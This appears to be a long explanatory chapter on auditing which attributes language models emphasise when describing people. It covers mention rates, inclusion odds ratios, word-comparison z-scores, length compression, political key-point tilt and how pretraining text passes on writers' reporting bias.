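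### Mention rates and the inclusion odds ratio

The simplest score is the *mention rate*, the share of profiles that mention an attribute. The auditor's results might look like this, next to the rates from human-written profiles of women surgeons with the same kinds of attributes.

| Attribute | Maren (%) | Martin (%) | Human-written profiles of women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100 | 100 | 98 |
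| Research prize | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Teaching | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| Children | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Sailing or another hobby | 30 | 50 | 20 |

To compare the model's priorities with the writers', she ranks the attributes in each column and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Children rank fourth in Maren's profiles and second in the human ones, the prize and teaching each rank one place higher in Maren's, and the other two attributes rank the same in both. The squared differences add up to 6, so with five attributes ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Shuffling five attributes at random would give a ρ at least this high about 12% of the time, so a serious comparison needs a longer list.

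For the comparison between Maren and Martin, the auditor can borrow a score from Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*. They wanted to know whether a summariser is more likely to keep a person from the original article if the person is a man or a woman. They call such a difference *inclusion bias*, and measure it with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

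score = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − 1

In Steen and Markert's version, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the summary keeps a person from each group. To adapt the score to attributes, we can redefine them as the probabilities that a profile keeps an attribute for each group. The model keeps the mention of Maren's children in 60 of 100 profiles, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. It keeps the mention of Martin's in 40 of 100, so the odds are 0.67. The ratio is 2.25, and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1.25, where 0 would mean no difference. Steen and Markert always divide the larger odds by the smaller, so the score cannot be negative, and an auditor has to report separately which group had the higher odds.

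A difference near 0% or 100% changes the odds by a larger factor than an equal difference near 50%. The prize appears in 90 of Martin's profiles and 80 of Maren's, half the gap for children, but its odds are 9 and 4, so its score is also 1.25. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 2.96 for children and from just below 0 to 4.1 for the prize, so the difference for the prize might be chance. Operations, which every profile mentions, have no finite odds unless the auditor adds a small amount, commonly a half, to each count.

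Those intervals cover only the randomness in the model's responses to one fact sheet. A fact sheet about a different surgeon with a different prize might give different results. Steen and Markert dealt with this by making 20 versions of each of 683 newswire articles, with varying assignments of names and pronouns, and calculating separate intervals for the choice of articles and the choice of assignments. To check that the score could detect a known bias, they told a Llama 2 model to focus on the women, and its score rose to 0.71, from 0.04 under ordinary instructions.

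### Comparing words

A codebook covers only what its writer thought to include. The alternative is to compare all the words in two sets of texts and see which ones distinguish them, but many differences arise by chance. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed this with US Senate speeches on abortion. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put words such as "the" and "to" at the top, because the rates of very common words vary most by chance. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

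Their solution starts with the logarithm of the odds ratio, which treats the two groups symmetrically. To each word's count they add a *prior*, an imaginary number of earlier uses. With an *informative* prior, that number is proportional to how common the word is in some broader set of texts. This pulls the estimate towards no difference unless there is enough evidence to outweigh it. They then divide by the estimate's standard error to get a *z-score*:

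d = ln[(a + prior) / (other words in A + their prior)] − ln[(b + prior) / (other words in B + their prior)]

z = d / √[1/(a + prior) + 1/(b + prior)]

Here a and b are the word's counts in text sets A and B. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is conventionally considered significant.

Suppose the word "children" appears 60 times in Maren's profiles and 80 times in Martin's, because the model mentions his children less often but writes more about them when it does. Each set has 12,000 words, and the auditor adds a prior of 10,000 words to each, 10 of them "children". Then d is ln(70/21,930) − ln(90/21,910), or −0.25, and z is −1.6. The word is more associated with Martin, though not significantly, while the inclusion score was higher for Maren. Suppose also that "regatta" appears three times in Martin's profiles and never in Maren's, and that its prior count is 0.1. Its log-odds difference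 is −3.4, more than ten times the size of the one for "children", but its z-score is only −1.1. Without the prior and the standard error, "regatta" would rank first.

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied this method to language models. The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to describe imaginary people of five ethnicities and three genders, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 15 samples for each of six prompts, which gave 90 descriptions per group from each model and 2,700 in all. They treated "white" and "man" as the unmarked defaults. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if it passed the threshold in separate comparisons with the descriptions of white people and the descriptions of men.

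The distinctive words for white people included "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". For Middle Eastern people they included "headscarf", "religious" and "culture", and for non-binary people "gender", "identity", "norms" and "pronouns". Cheng and colleagues point out that the words for non-binary people concern only their relationship to their gender. Almost all the distinctive words were neutral or flattering, so a search for insults would have missed them.

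The results mix emphasis with stereotype. No facts exist about an imaginary Middle Eastern woman, so when a model gives her a headscarf, the detail reflects both what the model associates with such women and which attributes it tends to mention. Running the same word comparison on the Holt profiles would isolate emphasis, because the fact sheet specifies what is true.

Words that differ for grammatical reasons cause a smaller problem. "Mother" would distinguish Maren's profiles from Martin's even if the model wrote about their children in the same way. Steen and Markert merged such pairs into single items before comparing news articles that mentioned mostly women with articles that mentioned mostly men. The merged item "father/mother" was still far more common in the articles that mentioned mostly women, which means journalists mentioned parents more often in those articles.

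### What survives when space runs out

*Length compression* measures salience by asking for shorter and shorter versions of a text and treating whatever stays longest as most salient. A writer who can fit nearly everything into 200 words has to choose what to keep when limited to ten. Jan Trienes and colleagues developed the method in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, using 13 models and four kinds of document: 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts.

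Each model summarised each document five times at each length of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. GPT-4o then wrote questions that the summaries answered, such as what condition a trial treated, and the researchers grouped questions with the same meaning. This left 10 to 21 questions for each kind of document. For every document, a further model answered each question and split the answer into single claims, and another checked which claims each summary supported. If the full answer contains four claims and a 20-word summary supports one, the question scores 0.25 at that length.

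The average for a question covers only the documents that answer it, so it is close to a true rate of mention, like the one Ziems and Yang could calculate for a victim's race. This allowed Trienes and colleagues to separate how often the documents discuss a topic from how much priority the summaries give it. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects and 40% discussed biological markers, but the summaries consistently represented both when the abstracts discussed them.

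Each model was very consistent in what it kept. When Trienes and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, a model's scores for the questions correlated with its earlier scores at 0.98 on average. Different models also kept broadly similar information, and models from the same developer were not reliably more alike in this than models from different developers.

Asking the models directly worked much less well. When Trienes and colleagues had them rate each question's importance from 1 to 5, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with what the same models kept in summaries, and the best model reached 0.56. An auditor therefore cannot rely on asking a model what matters about a surgeon to find out what it emphasises.

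The match with people was weaker still. Eighteen specialists rated the same questions, and their ratings correlated at 0.24 on average with what the models kept, compared with 0.22 for summaries made by picking text at random. The models are not the only reason for the weak match, since the specialists often disagreed with each other, with correlations ranging from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings. They also rated questions rather than writing summaries, so their ratings may not match what they would have kept.

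Compressing profiles can change how attributes rank by mention rate. Suppose that when the auditor asks for 20 words about Maren, the model mentions her operations in every profile, the children in 50%, the prize in 10%, teaching in 2%, and sailing in none. In the 120-word profiles, the model mentioned the prize much more often than the children. In the short ones, the children rank second, and the ranking matches the one from the human-written profiles exactly, so ρ rises from 0.70 to 1.

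An attribute may remain after compression because it takes few words to state, and this problem matters more for people than for clinical trials. "Mother of two" takes three words, while "won a national prize for research on organ rejection" takes nine. The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing attributes of similar length, or by checking whether a short phrase for the prize, such as "prizewinning", also disappears.

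A related method collects several summaries of a fixed length. *GUM-SAGE* (2025) scores a person in a document by how many of five summaries mention them. All five summaries of Einstein's biography would mention Einstein, some might mention Niels Bohr, and probably none would mention Einstein's uncle. Earlier research asked people directly who was important, and had to discard nearly 20% of the labels as untrustworthy. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) explains that one summary may include something trivial by chance, but all five are unlikely to include the same trivial thing. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) extends the count from people and things to propositions. Measuring emphasis on attributes requires this extension, because a statement of an attribute, such as "Maren Holt has two children", is a proposition.

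### Emphasis within an answer

Mention rates and compression show what a model includes, but not how it arranges that content. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured both in their study of contested political questions. They used a debater's list of 243 *key points* as their reference. They asked each of the eight models every question five times under six conditions, with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words and with no limit.

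A judge, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then decided for each key point whether an answer asserted it, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. This leads to five measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts.
- *Priority* uses compression. A key point is Core if the model asserts it in at least half its answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words, Contextual if it manages this at only some limits, Marginal if it appears but never reaches half, and Absent if it never appears.
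- *Elaboration* is the share of an answer's words that go to a key point. Words that serve several key points count in equal parts towards each. In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", the point about bullying gets "reduce", "bullying" and half of "uniforms", or 2.5 words. In a 100-word answer, its elaboration is 2.5%.
- *Position* is which side the first argument supports.
- *Assertion asymmetry* is how much the balance of space between the two sides changes when dismissed key points no longer count.

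To summarise the political lean of the first three, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan calculated a *tilt*. They counted libertarian or left-wing key points as positive and authoritarian or right-wing ones as negative, then averaged. Nineteen topics concerned the social axis (libertarian to authoritarian) and nine the economic axis (left to right). "Libertarian" here means favouring personal freedom over collective authority, so a defence of gun ownership counts as libertarian. Because the list has slightly more libertarian and left-wing points, a model that treated all points equally would score +0.04 on the social axis and +0.06 on the economic axis.

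| Average across eight models | Social axis (libertarian positive) | Economic axis (left positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority tilt | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Elaboration tilt | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| First argument is libertarian or left | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Assertion asymmetry | +0.07 | +0.03 |

Every model leaned libertarian on all five measures. The economic results were less uniform. Grok 4's coverage leaned left, but less than the list itself does, and the dismissals shifted the balance slightly to the right for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The social lean is stronger when measured by what models keep under pressure, but the economic lean is stronger when measured by space.

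On social questions, models dismissed 9.6% of the authoritarian arguments they opened with and 2.0% of the libertarian ones. Counting only first arguments therefore understates the libertarian lean, because some answers open with an authoritarian argument and then reject it.

Two findings matter for interpreting these measurements. Only 13% to 22% of key points were Core, depending on the model, and models whose answers varied more between runs had fewer Core points (ρ = −0.85), so a small Core may reflect inconsistency rather than selectiveness. Models also treat length limits differently. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 on average and Grok 4 wrote 280. Claude covered more key points, but most of the difference disappeared when Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared answers of similar actual length.

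### From arguments to people

The framework's arithmetic is fairly easy to apply to people, but its categories are harder to adapt. The list of key points becomes a list of attributes that the auditor must know are true of the person. The auditor puts anything the model adds in a separate pool, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did with arguments outside their list, because an invented attribute is an error rather than a choice of emphasis.

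Attributes also don't have opposing sides the way a debate over capital punishment does. An auditor can therefore interpret the emphasis on a surgeon's children, for example, only by comparing it with the emphasis in text about another person or with a set standard. A single phrase also often states several attributes, as "the first woman to lead the unit" states both gender and career. The rule for shared words can divide such a phrase between attributes, but pronouns reveal gender in nearly every sentence, so the codebook has to specify whether they count.

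Dismissal also means something different for an attribute than for an argument. Suppose 15 of the 60 profiles that mention Maren's children dismiss them as irrelevant, in sentences like "Having two children never held her back." If the auditor counts only the other 45, the inclusion score against Martin's 40 falls from 1.25 to 0.23. Excluding dismissals makes sense for an argument but probably not for an attribute, because the reader still learns of the children, and the sentence raises a doubt that nobody had expressed.

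The table below applies all the measures to the Holts' children. It assumes that when the model mentions them, it uses 8 words in Maren's profiles, usually in the second sentence, and 20 words in Martin's, usually in the last. It also assumes that the model never mentions them in 20-word profiles of Martin.

| Measure | Maren | Martin | More emphasis on the children for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention rate | 60% | 40% | Maren |
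| Inclusion score | 1.25 | (comparison) | Maren |
| Typical position | second sentence | last sentence | Maren |
| Priority tier | Core | Marginal | Maren |
| Share of all words | 4.0% | 6.7% | Martin |
| Uses of "children" | 60 | 80 | Martin, not significantly |

Coverage does not reveal the difference in emphasis here. The average profile states 68% of the attributes for Maren and 70% for Martin, because the model mentions her children more often but leaves out her sailing and her prize more often.

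All of these figures are correct. The model presents Maren's children as part of who she is, and Martin's as a longer anecdote at the end. An auditor who reported only the share of words would conclude that the model emphasises children more when it describes fathers. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. That seems the right practice for descriptions of people too.

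### Word lists, prompts and judges

Keyword searches take little effort but can easily miss mentions of an attribute. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave models personas and measured how often their self-introductions stated each assigned attribute. For Nigerian nationality, it searched for the country's name, Lagos, Abuja, Yoruba and Igbo, so an introduction that mentioned only growing up in Kano would not count. According to the paper, a low mention rate means only that a model rarely states an attribute. The attribute may still influence the rest of the text.

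Cheng and colleagues began with an existing list of stereotypes about Black people and found that GPT-3.5 used more of the listed words in its descriptions of white people. The model called white people "tall" and "athletic", which were both on the list. The list also missed the language of strength and resilience that was common in the descriptions of Black women.

Steen and Markert showed how a word list can mislead. They built four crude summarisers for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and scored each by how far the share of male and female words in its summaries departed from an even split. One took three sentences at random and scored 0.15. Another, which they named "Sexist", picked the sentences with the most male words from articles about sport and those with the most female words from articles about families. It scored 0.02, the best of the four, because its two biases cancelled out.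 When they compared the summaries with the articles instead of with an even split, the random summariser scored 0.02 and "Sexist" scored 0.10. But a third summariser, which ignored gender and took more sentences from sports articles, scored 0.14, worse than "Sexist".

The wording of the prompt can produce the emphasis that the auditor is trying to measure. Cheng and colleagues tried six wordings and found no significant differences in the top words, but all six named the person's group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared such labels with indirect cues. When the prompt suggested the group through a name, or used an interview format, fewer of the Middle Eastern personas used words about religion and fewer of the non-binary personas focused on gender identity. A prompt that says "describe a non-binary person" gives the model no information about the person except gender, so a description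 focused on gender is unsurprising. The Holt test avoids this problem by stating five attributes and using a name to indicate the sixth.

A coding model can also be biased, even when its kappa is high. Suppose half of Maren's profiles and half of Martin's mention their children. The coding model detects 95% of the mentions of a mother's children but only 75% of the mentions of a father's, and makes no other mistakes. It would find children in 47.5% of Maren's profiles and 37.5% of Martin's, giving an inclusion score of 0.51 when the true score is 0. Its kappa against a perfect human coder would be 0.85.

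Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan checked their judge against two people on 200 items for each task. On whether an answer included a key point, the judge agreed with the two people at kappas of 0.90 and 0.89, and they agreed with each other at 0.85. Agreement was weakest on dismissal, at around 80% for both the people and the judge. For the division of words among key points, the people reviewed the judge's work instead of doing their own, and approved 88% to 89% of sentences. That figure may be too high, because reviewers tend to accept what is already in front of them. The samples covered different models and lengths, but the agreement figures do not show whether the judge made more mistakes on one political side, which would tilt the results.

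For the Holts, the auditor could test for such errors by swapping the names and pronouns in finished profiles and having the judge code both versions. Any difference in the codes would then come from the judge.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether the model overemphasises Maren's children depends on the comparison. It mentions them more often than Martin's, but slightly less often than people do in profiles of women surgeons (60% against 65%). If the children take up 10% of the fact sheet (20 of its 200 words), the model gives them a much smaller share than the sheet does, for both surgeons.

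Each baseline measures something different. A corpus baseline shows whether the model resembles human writers, but a perfect match would mean only that the model had inherited their habits, which may be skewed. A source document shows what the model changed. For summaries, the choice between a source document and an even split between women and men is partly moral. Steen and Markert prefer the source document because they want a summariser to be faithful to an article without amplifying its bias. Other researchers have used the even split, which requires a summariser to correct an imbalance in the news.

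Comparing texts about *another group* captures the differences that readers encounter, but it mixes the writer's habits with real differences between people's lives. The Wikipedia studies had this problem until Field and colleagues paired similar biographies. A *counterfactual pair* removes the differences between lives, so it gives the strongest evidence that gender itself changed the text. But it works only for attributes that the auditor can swap believably. Steen and Markert note that in articles about historical events, a changed name can contradict the facts. Details such as a pregnancy or a career in a women's football league are no longer believable when the person's gender is swapped.

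A baseline can also change over time. In the audit of French headlines, the overall share that the classifiers flagged for salience rose from 31.7% in 2022 to 38.1% in 2025. A group whose rate rose by five points over those years would have received more emphasis than before, but less relative to the average. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* therefore compares each group with the average for the same year. Jews, Muslims and the far right ranked highest every year.

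## How pretraining passes on the emphasis of its texts

If an auditor finds that a model mentions Maren Holt's children more often than Martin's, the training text is an obvious possible cause. A model trained to predict what writers put next should learn how they tend to write about mothers and fathers. Simple arithmetic shows how much skew to expect.

### Two rates multiplied together

As with the photo captions, two rates determine how often an attribute appears in text:

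mention rate = share of people with the attribute × share of those people for whom writers state it

Suppose 10% of physicists are women, and writers describe 50% of the women as "female" and 2% of the men as "male". "Female" then appears in 5% of descriptions of physicists (0.10 × 0.50) and "male" in 1.8% (0.90 × 0.02). Of the descriptions that contain either word, 74% contain "female", even though 90% of physicists are men.

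Pretraining pushes a model towards these mention rates, not towards the true shares of women and men. If the model gives "female" a probability of q wherever a description might include it, its average penalty is

−0.05 × ln q − 0.95 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.05, at 0.199. If the model used the true share of women, 0.10, the penalty would be 0.215.

The 5% alone is not enough to work out how many physicists are women, but the rest of the text contains clues. Here, 93% of descriptions state no gender, and about 95% of those are about men, so the pronoun that follows is usually "he". A model that predicts pronouns well can therefore learn that most physicists are men and that writers seldom mention it when a physicist is a man.

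The skew becomes much larger once the context reveals the person's gender. After a name like Maren, the best prediction for "female" is 50%, while after Martin the best prediction for "male" is 2%. The ratio between the two rates rises from 2.8 to 25.

Gordon and Van Durme named reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). Their program for extracting general claims from text found almost a million statements implying that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 implying that a person may have a spleen. Nearly everyone has both, so the difference comes from what people write about. *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models* (2024) hypothesises that models learn about social defaults in the same way from phrases such as "black president" and "female CEO".

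Writers' habits also differ between kinds of text, and a model can infer from a prompt's wording which kind it is continuing. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it "said" or was it "claimed"?*, gave GPT-2 models 11,735 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each pair showing a sentence before and after editors removed loaded wording. Positive words made up 5.0% of the smallest model's continuations of the loaded versions and 4.0% of its continuations of the neutral ones. For negative words, the figures were 4.9% and 3.8%. The differences are small, but the edits changed five words at most. A prompt written like a tabloid story may therefore lead a model to emphasise the attributes a tabloid would, even if the model was also trained on many professional directories.

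### Testing models for marked attributes

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, who counted racial descriptors in the news, built a dataset called MARB to look for the same patterns in models. They took 28,500 sentences from a large collection of web text, 9,500 each containing "a person", "a woman" and "a man". They then added a descriptor, changing "I was talking to a woman" to "I was talking to a trans woman", for example, and measured how much harder the new sentence was for a model to predict.

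Their measure is *perplexity*, which is based on the average penalty per token:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | tokens before it)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence. If a model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20.

Three of the six models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are *masked* models, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. For these, the formula uses all the other tokens in the sentence instead of only the earlier ones. The other three, Mistral, Llama and Gemma, predict from left to right, as chatbots do. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez tested the masked models on race and the left-to-right models on sexuality and gender identity. The dataset also covers disability, but they did not test any models on that part.

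For each descriptor, they ranked the changes in perplexity by size and calculated a *rank-biserial correlation*. To do this, they subtracted the total of the ranks for decreases from the total for increases, then divided the result by the sum of all the ranks. The score is 1 if the descriptor makes every sentence harder to predict and 0 if increases and decreases balance. A lower score means the model assigns the descriptor a higher probability in that context.

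| Model and descriptor | woman | man | person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "Asian" | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ALBERT, "Asian" | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa, "Asian" | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| BERT, "white" | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, "bisexual" | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, "transgender" | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Llama, "transgender" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, "transgender" | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

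Every score in the study was positive, which is unsurprising. If a sentence has a perplexity of 20, adding a token lowers the perplexity only if the token's probability is above 5%, assuming the other predictions stay the same. Even "Black", the most common descriptor in the news counts, came before "woman" only 1.6% of the time. The differences between scores are more informative than their sign.

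In all six models, descriptors raised perplexity less on average in sentences about "a woman" than in those about "a man" or "a person". Only two descriptors raised it more for "woman" than for "man", by 0.02 at most. One was "white" in BERT. The other was "straight" in all three left-to-right models, perhaps because "straight man" also means the serious half of a comedy duo.

Population shares cannot easily explain the result for "Asian", because roughly as many women as men are Asian. The models must have picked up on how people write about Asian women, or on which women they write about. The result for "bisexual" is less clear, since American surveys usually find more bisexual women than bisexual men.

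The masked models assigned "white" about the same likelihood as "black". BERT's overall scores were 0.71 and 0.74, and ALBERT's were 0.73 and 0.71. As in the news counts, the large number of white people makes up for how rarely writers state that someone is white.

Comparing different descriptors is risky, though. RoBERTa is case-sensitive, and its score was 0.89 for "Black" but 0.72 for "black", a difference as large as most of the gender differences. In Llama, "allosexual", a rare word for someone who is not asexual, scored 0.78, while "bisexual" scored 1.00. Models often split rare words into several tokens, and the later tokens may be easy to guess from the first, which would lower the average penalty. Comparing the same descriptor across "woman" and "man" avoids much of this problem.

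Adding a descriptor also lengthens the sentence, which itself affects perplexity. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez removed the shortest sentences to reduce this effect, but could not eliminate it. Nearly all of Llama's and Gemma's scores were above 0.9, which leaves little room for differences. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had the post-training of a current chatbot. Because the researchers compared the models with news text instead of the models' own training text, and did not change any model's training data, their results show that the models resemble writers but not why.

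### Do models exaggerate what they read?

Even a model that had learned the mention rates perfectly could write with a different emphasis, because its output also depends on how software picks words from its probabilities. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, an attribute with a 5% chance appears 5% of the time. If it always picks the most likely option, the attribute never appears. Many systems use a setting called *temperature* to choose something in between. When the choice is between stating an attribute and leaving it out, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 5% chance into 0.3% and a 60% chance into 69%. Common attributes become more common and rare ones almost disappear.

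Early studies also found exaggeration in the probabilities that models assign. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared American statistics on how often people do things or have things happen to them with the frequencies suggested by a large text collection and three models. They measured the difference between distributions using KL divergence, on which 0 means a perfect match. The text collection scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. All three models gave better estimates than the collection for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. But they overestimated rare events such as dying, even compared with how often the collection mentioned them.

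When Shwartz and Choi had BERT complete "The person is", the most likely verb was "killed", at 7.5%, followed by "married", at 6.6%. They suggest that BERT overestimates how often people die because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa was trained on more web text and overestimated newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. However, the text collection used for comparison was not the models' training corpus, so some of the apparent exaggeration may come from differences between the two.

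Research on the colours of objects at first seemed to confirm the pattern. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models amplified reporting bias by an average of 5.23% for objects that have one typical colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. For 198 objects with one typical colour, counting phrases in Google Books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time. After seeing five examples, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3% of the time and the largest PaLM model 80.8%. As the PaLM models grew, their answers for all objects moved closer to human judgements and slightly further from the Google Books counts.

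So large models can learn facts that writers seldom state, and the older finding does not hold for models in general. But Liu and colleagues asked what colour *most* bananas are, and a model can correctly answer "yellow" yet almost never write "yellow banana". It can also learn that most physicists are men and still write "female physicist" far more readily than "male physicist". Pretraining favours learning the facts, because they help the model predict pronouns and much else, but it does not favour correcting the writers' emphasis, which is part of what the model is trained to predict. A larger model should, if anything, reproduce that emphasis more exactly.

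### The order of facts

The same process teaches a model where attributes usually appear, for example that an engineer's job usually comes straight after the name. The arrangement of facts in training text also affects which facts a model can later recall. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed this using biographies of 100,000 invented people.

Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, every person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, going through them 540 times. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

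The model had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time, but it could answer only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Adding variety to the training text raised that share substantially.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
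| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

In the basic version, the model answered 33% of questions about birth dates correctly and did very badly on everything else. The birth date always came straight after the name, and this fixed order made it easier to recall from the name than the other five facts, although all six appeared equally often and took up one sentence each.

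To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. With one biography in a fixed order, the classifiers could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, because the model had linked the employer to the whole string of earlier facts. With five reworded and shuffled versions, the model linked each fact to the name, so the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

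A handful of independently written articles may therefore make a fact easier to recall than a thousand copies of one press release. This matters for emphasis because a model writing about someone from memory often has little more than a name to start from, and it can only emphasise what it can recall from that name. In the basic version, the model could sometimes recall the birth date but almost never the employer.

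Models trained on real corpora can recall facts about people more easily than the basic experiment suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person, in a fixed order. Biographies of well-documented people can also help a model answer questions about obscure ones. Adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, raised accuracy for a group with one biography each from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text did not have this effect, so the benefit seems to depend on biographies of a similar form.

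Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the model could recall a fact when asked, not whether it would mention the fact unprompted. Their results show that order affects which facts a model can recall, but they don't show which of those facts it would mention first.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Most developers keep their training text private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the corpora behind its OLMo models, so researchers can search them for documents that might explain an answer. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for what OLMo-7B wrote about the food and clothing of people from 110 cultures. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions per culture for each topic.

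For every food or garment, Li and colleagues searched the corpus for documents that also named the culture. A document counted as evidence of a link if it named that culture at least as often as all the others combined, or at least half as often if the item appeared within two sentences of the culture's name. They then calculated what share of the documents mentioning the item were evidence for each culture. If one culture's share was far above the rest, they concluded that the model had memorised the link, as with miso soup and Japan.

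The more documents mentioned a culture, the more memorised items the model produced for it, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because a culture that few documents mention has little chance of passing the test. Sixty-five of the 110 cultures had no memorised clothing.

Even for well-documented cultures, the model mostly wrote about generic items. Those it produced for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken and jeans, appeared in 79% of the food completions and 91% of the clothing ones. Memorised items appeared in an average of 4% of food completions and 0.8% of clothing ones, though memorised foods appeared in 42% of the completions for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. Almost all the generic garments were at least a thousand times as frequent in the corpus as the memorised ones.

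This result is compatible with the idea that models favour marked attributes, even though a kimono is more distinctive than jeans. The prompt had already mentioned the person's culture and required some kind of clothing, so the model only had to choose which clothing to name, and words that are common everywhere had an advantage. Auditors should therefore measure how often a model raises an attribute separately from what it says when it does, because training text can make a model raise unusual attributes more often and still favour ordinary details once an attribute has come up.

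Searches of this kind can identify plausible sources for an answer but cannot prove that those sources caused it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which traced harmful behaviour to types of training document, notes this limit in its own results. It says the direct test is to add such documents or filter them out during training, but it did not run this test for lack of resources.

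Comparing a model at different stages of training gives somewhat stronger evidence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, where a score of 0.5 means no overall preference. The model scored 0.46 before training, 0.55 after 10,000 steps and 0.59 after 66,200. Training must have produced the preference, since it was absent at the start, but the scores don't show which texts were responsible, and they measure stereotypes rather than emphasis.

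### Changing the text

The most direct way to establish a cause is to edit the training text and retrain the model. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) does this without the expense of repeating all of pretraining. It uses OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining, along with the training text in its original order. Nadkarni and colleagues started from one of these copies, edited the next batch of text, and trained the model on it. For comparison, they also trained the same copy on the original text.

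In one experiment, researchers gave models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun meant. They chose pairs of sentences that the model got right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. They then found training documents that mentioned those jobs and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and other pronouns shrank after 500 training steps on the edited text for a model with one billion parameters, and after 150 for one with seven billion. It shrank both for jobs associated with men and for those associated with women. The rest of the text and its order stayed the same, so the edited pronouns must have caused the change.

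A second experiment shows how hard it is to identify all the text responsible for what a model learns. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as Paris and France in "Paris is the capital of France". These were 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and stage of training. The model became worse at those facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17% to 44% of the batch. Removing every sentence that links an attribute to a group might likewise leave much of the model's association between them in place.

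*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) studies grammar but comes closer to changing a mention rate. English speakers can often choose between forms such as "sent a letter to her" and "sent her a letter", but with some verbs only the first sounds natural. The study further trained a small GPT-2 model on text that changed how often each form appeared with ten verbs. The model's preference for the usual form began at a score of about 0.9. Tripling the usual form raised the score by 0.73, making the two forms equally common lowered it by 0.43, and tripling the unusual form lowered it by only 0.29. Frequency clearly mattered, but adding the usual form had a larger effect than adding the unusual one. If emphasis on people behaves similarly, adding profiles that break a pattern may change a model less than adding the same number that follow it.

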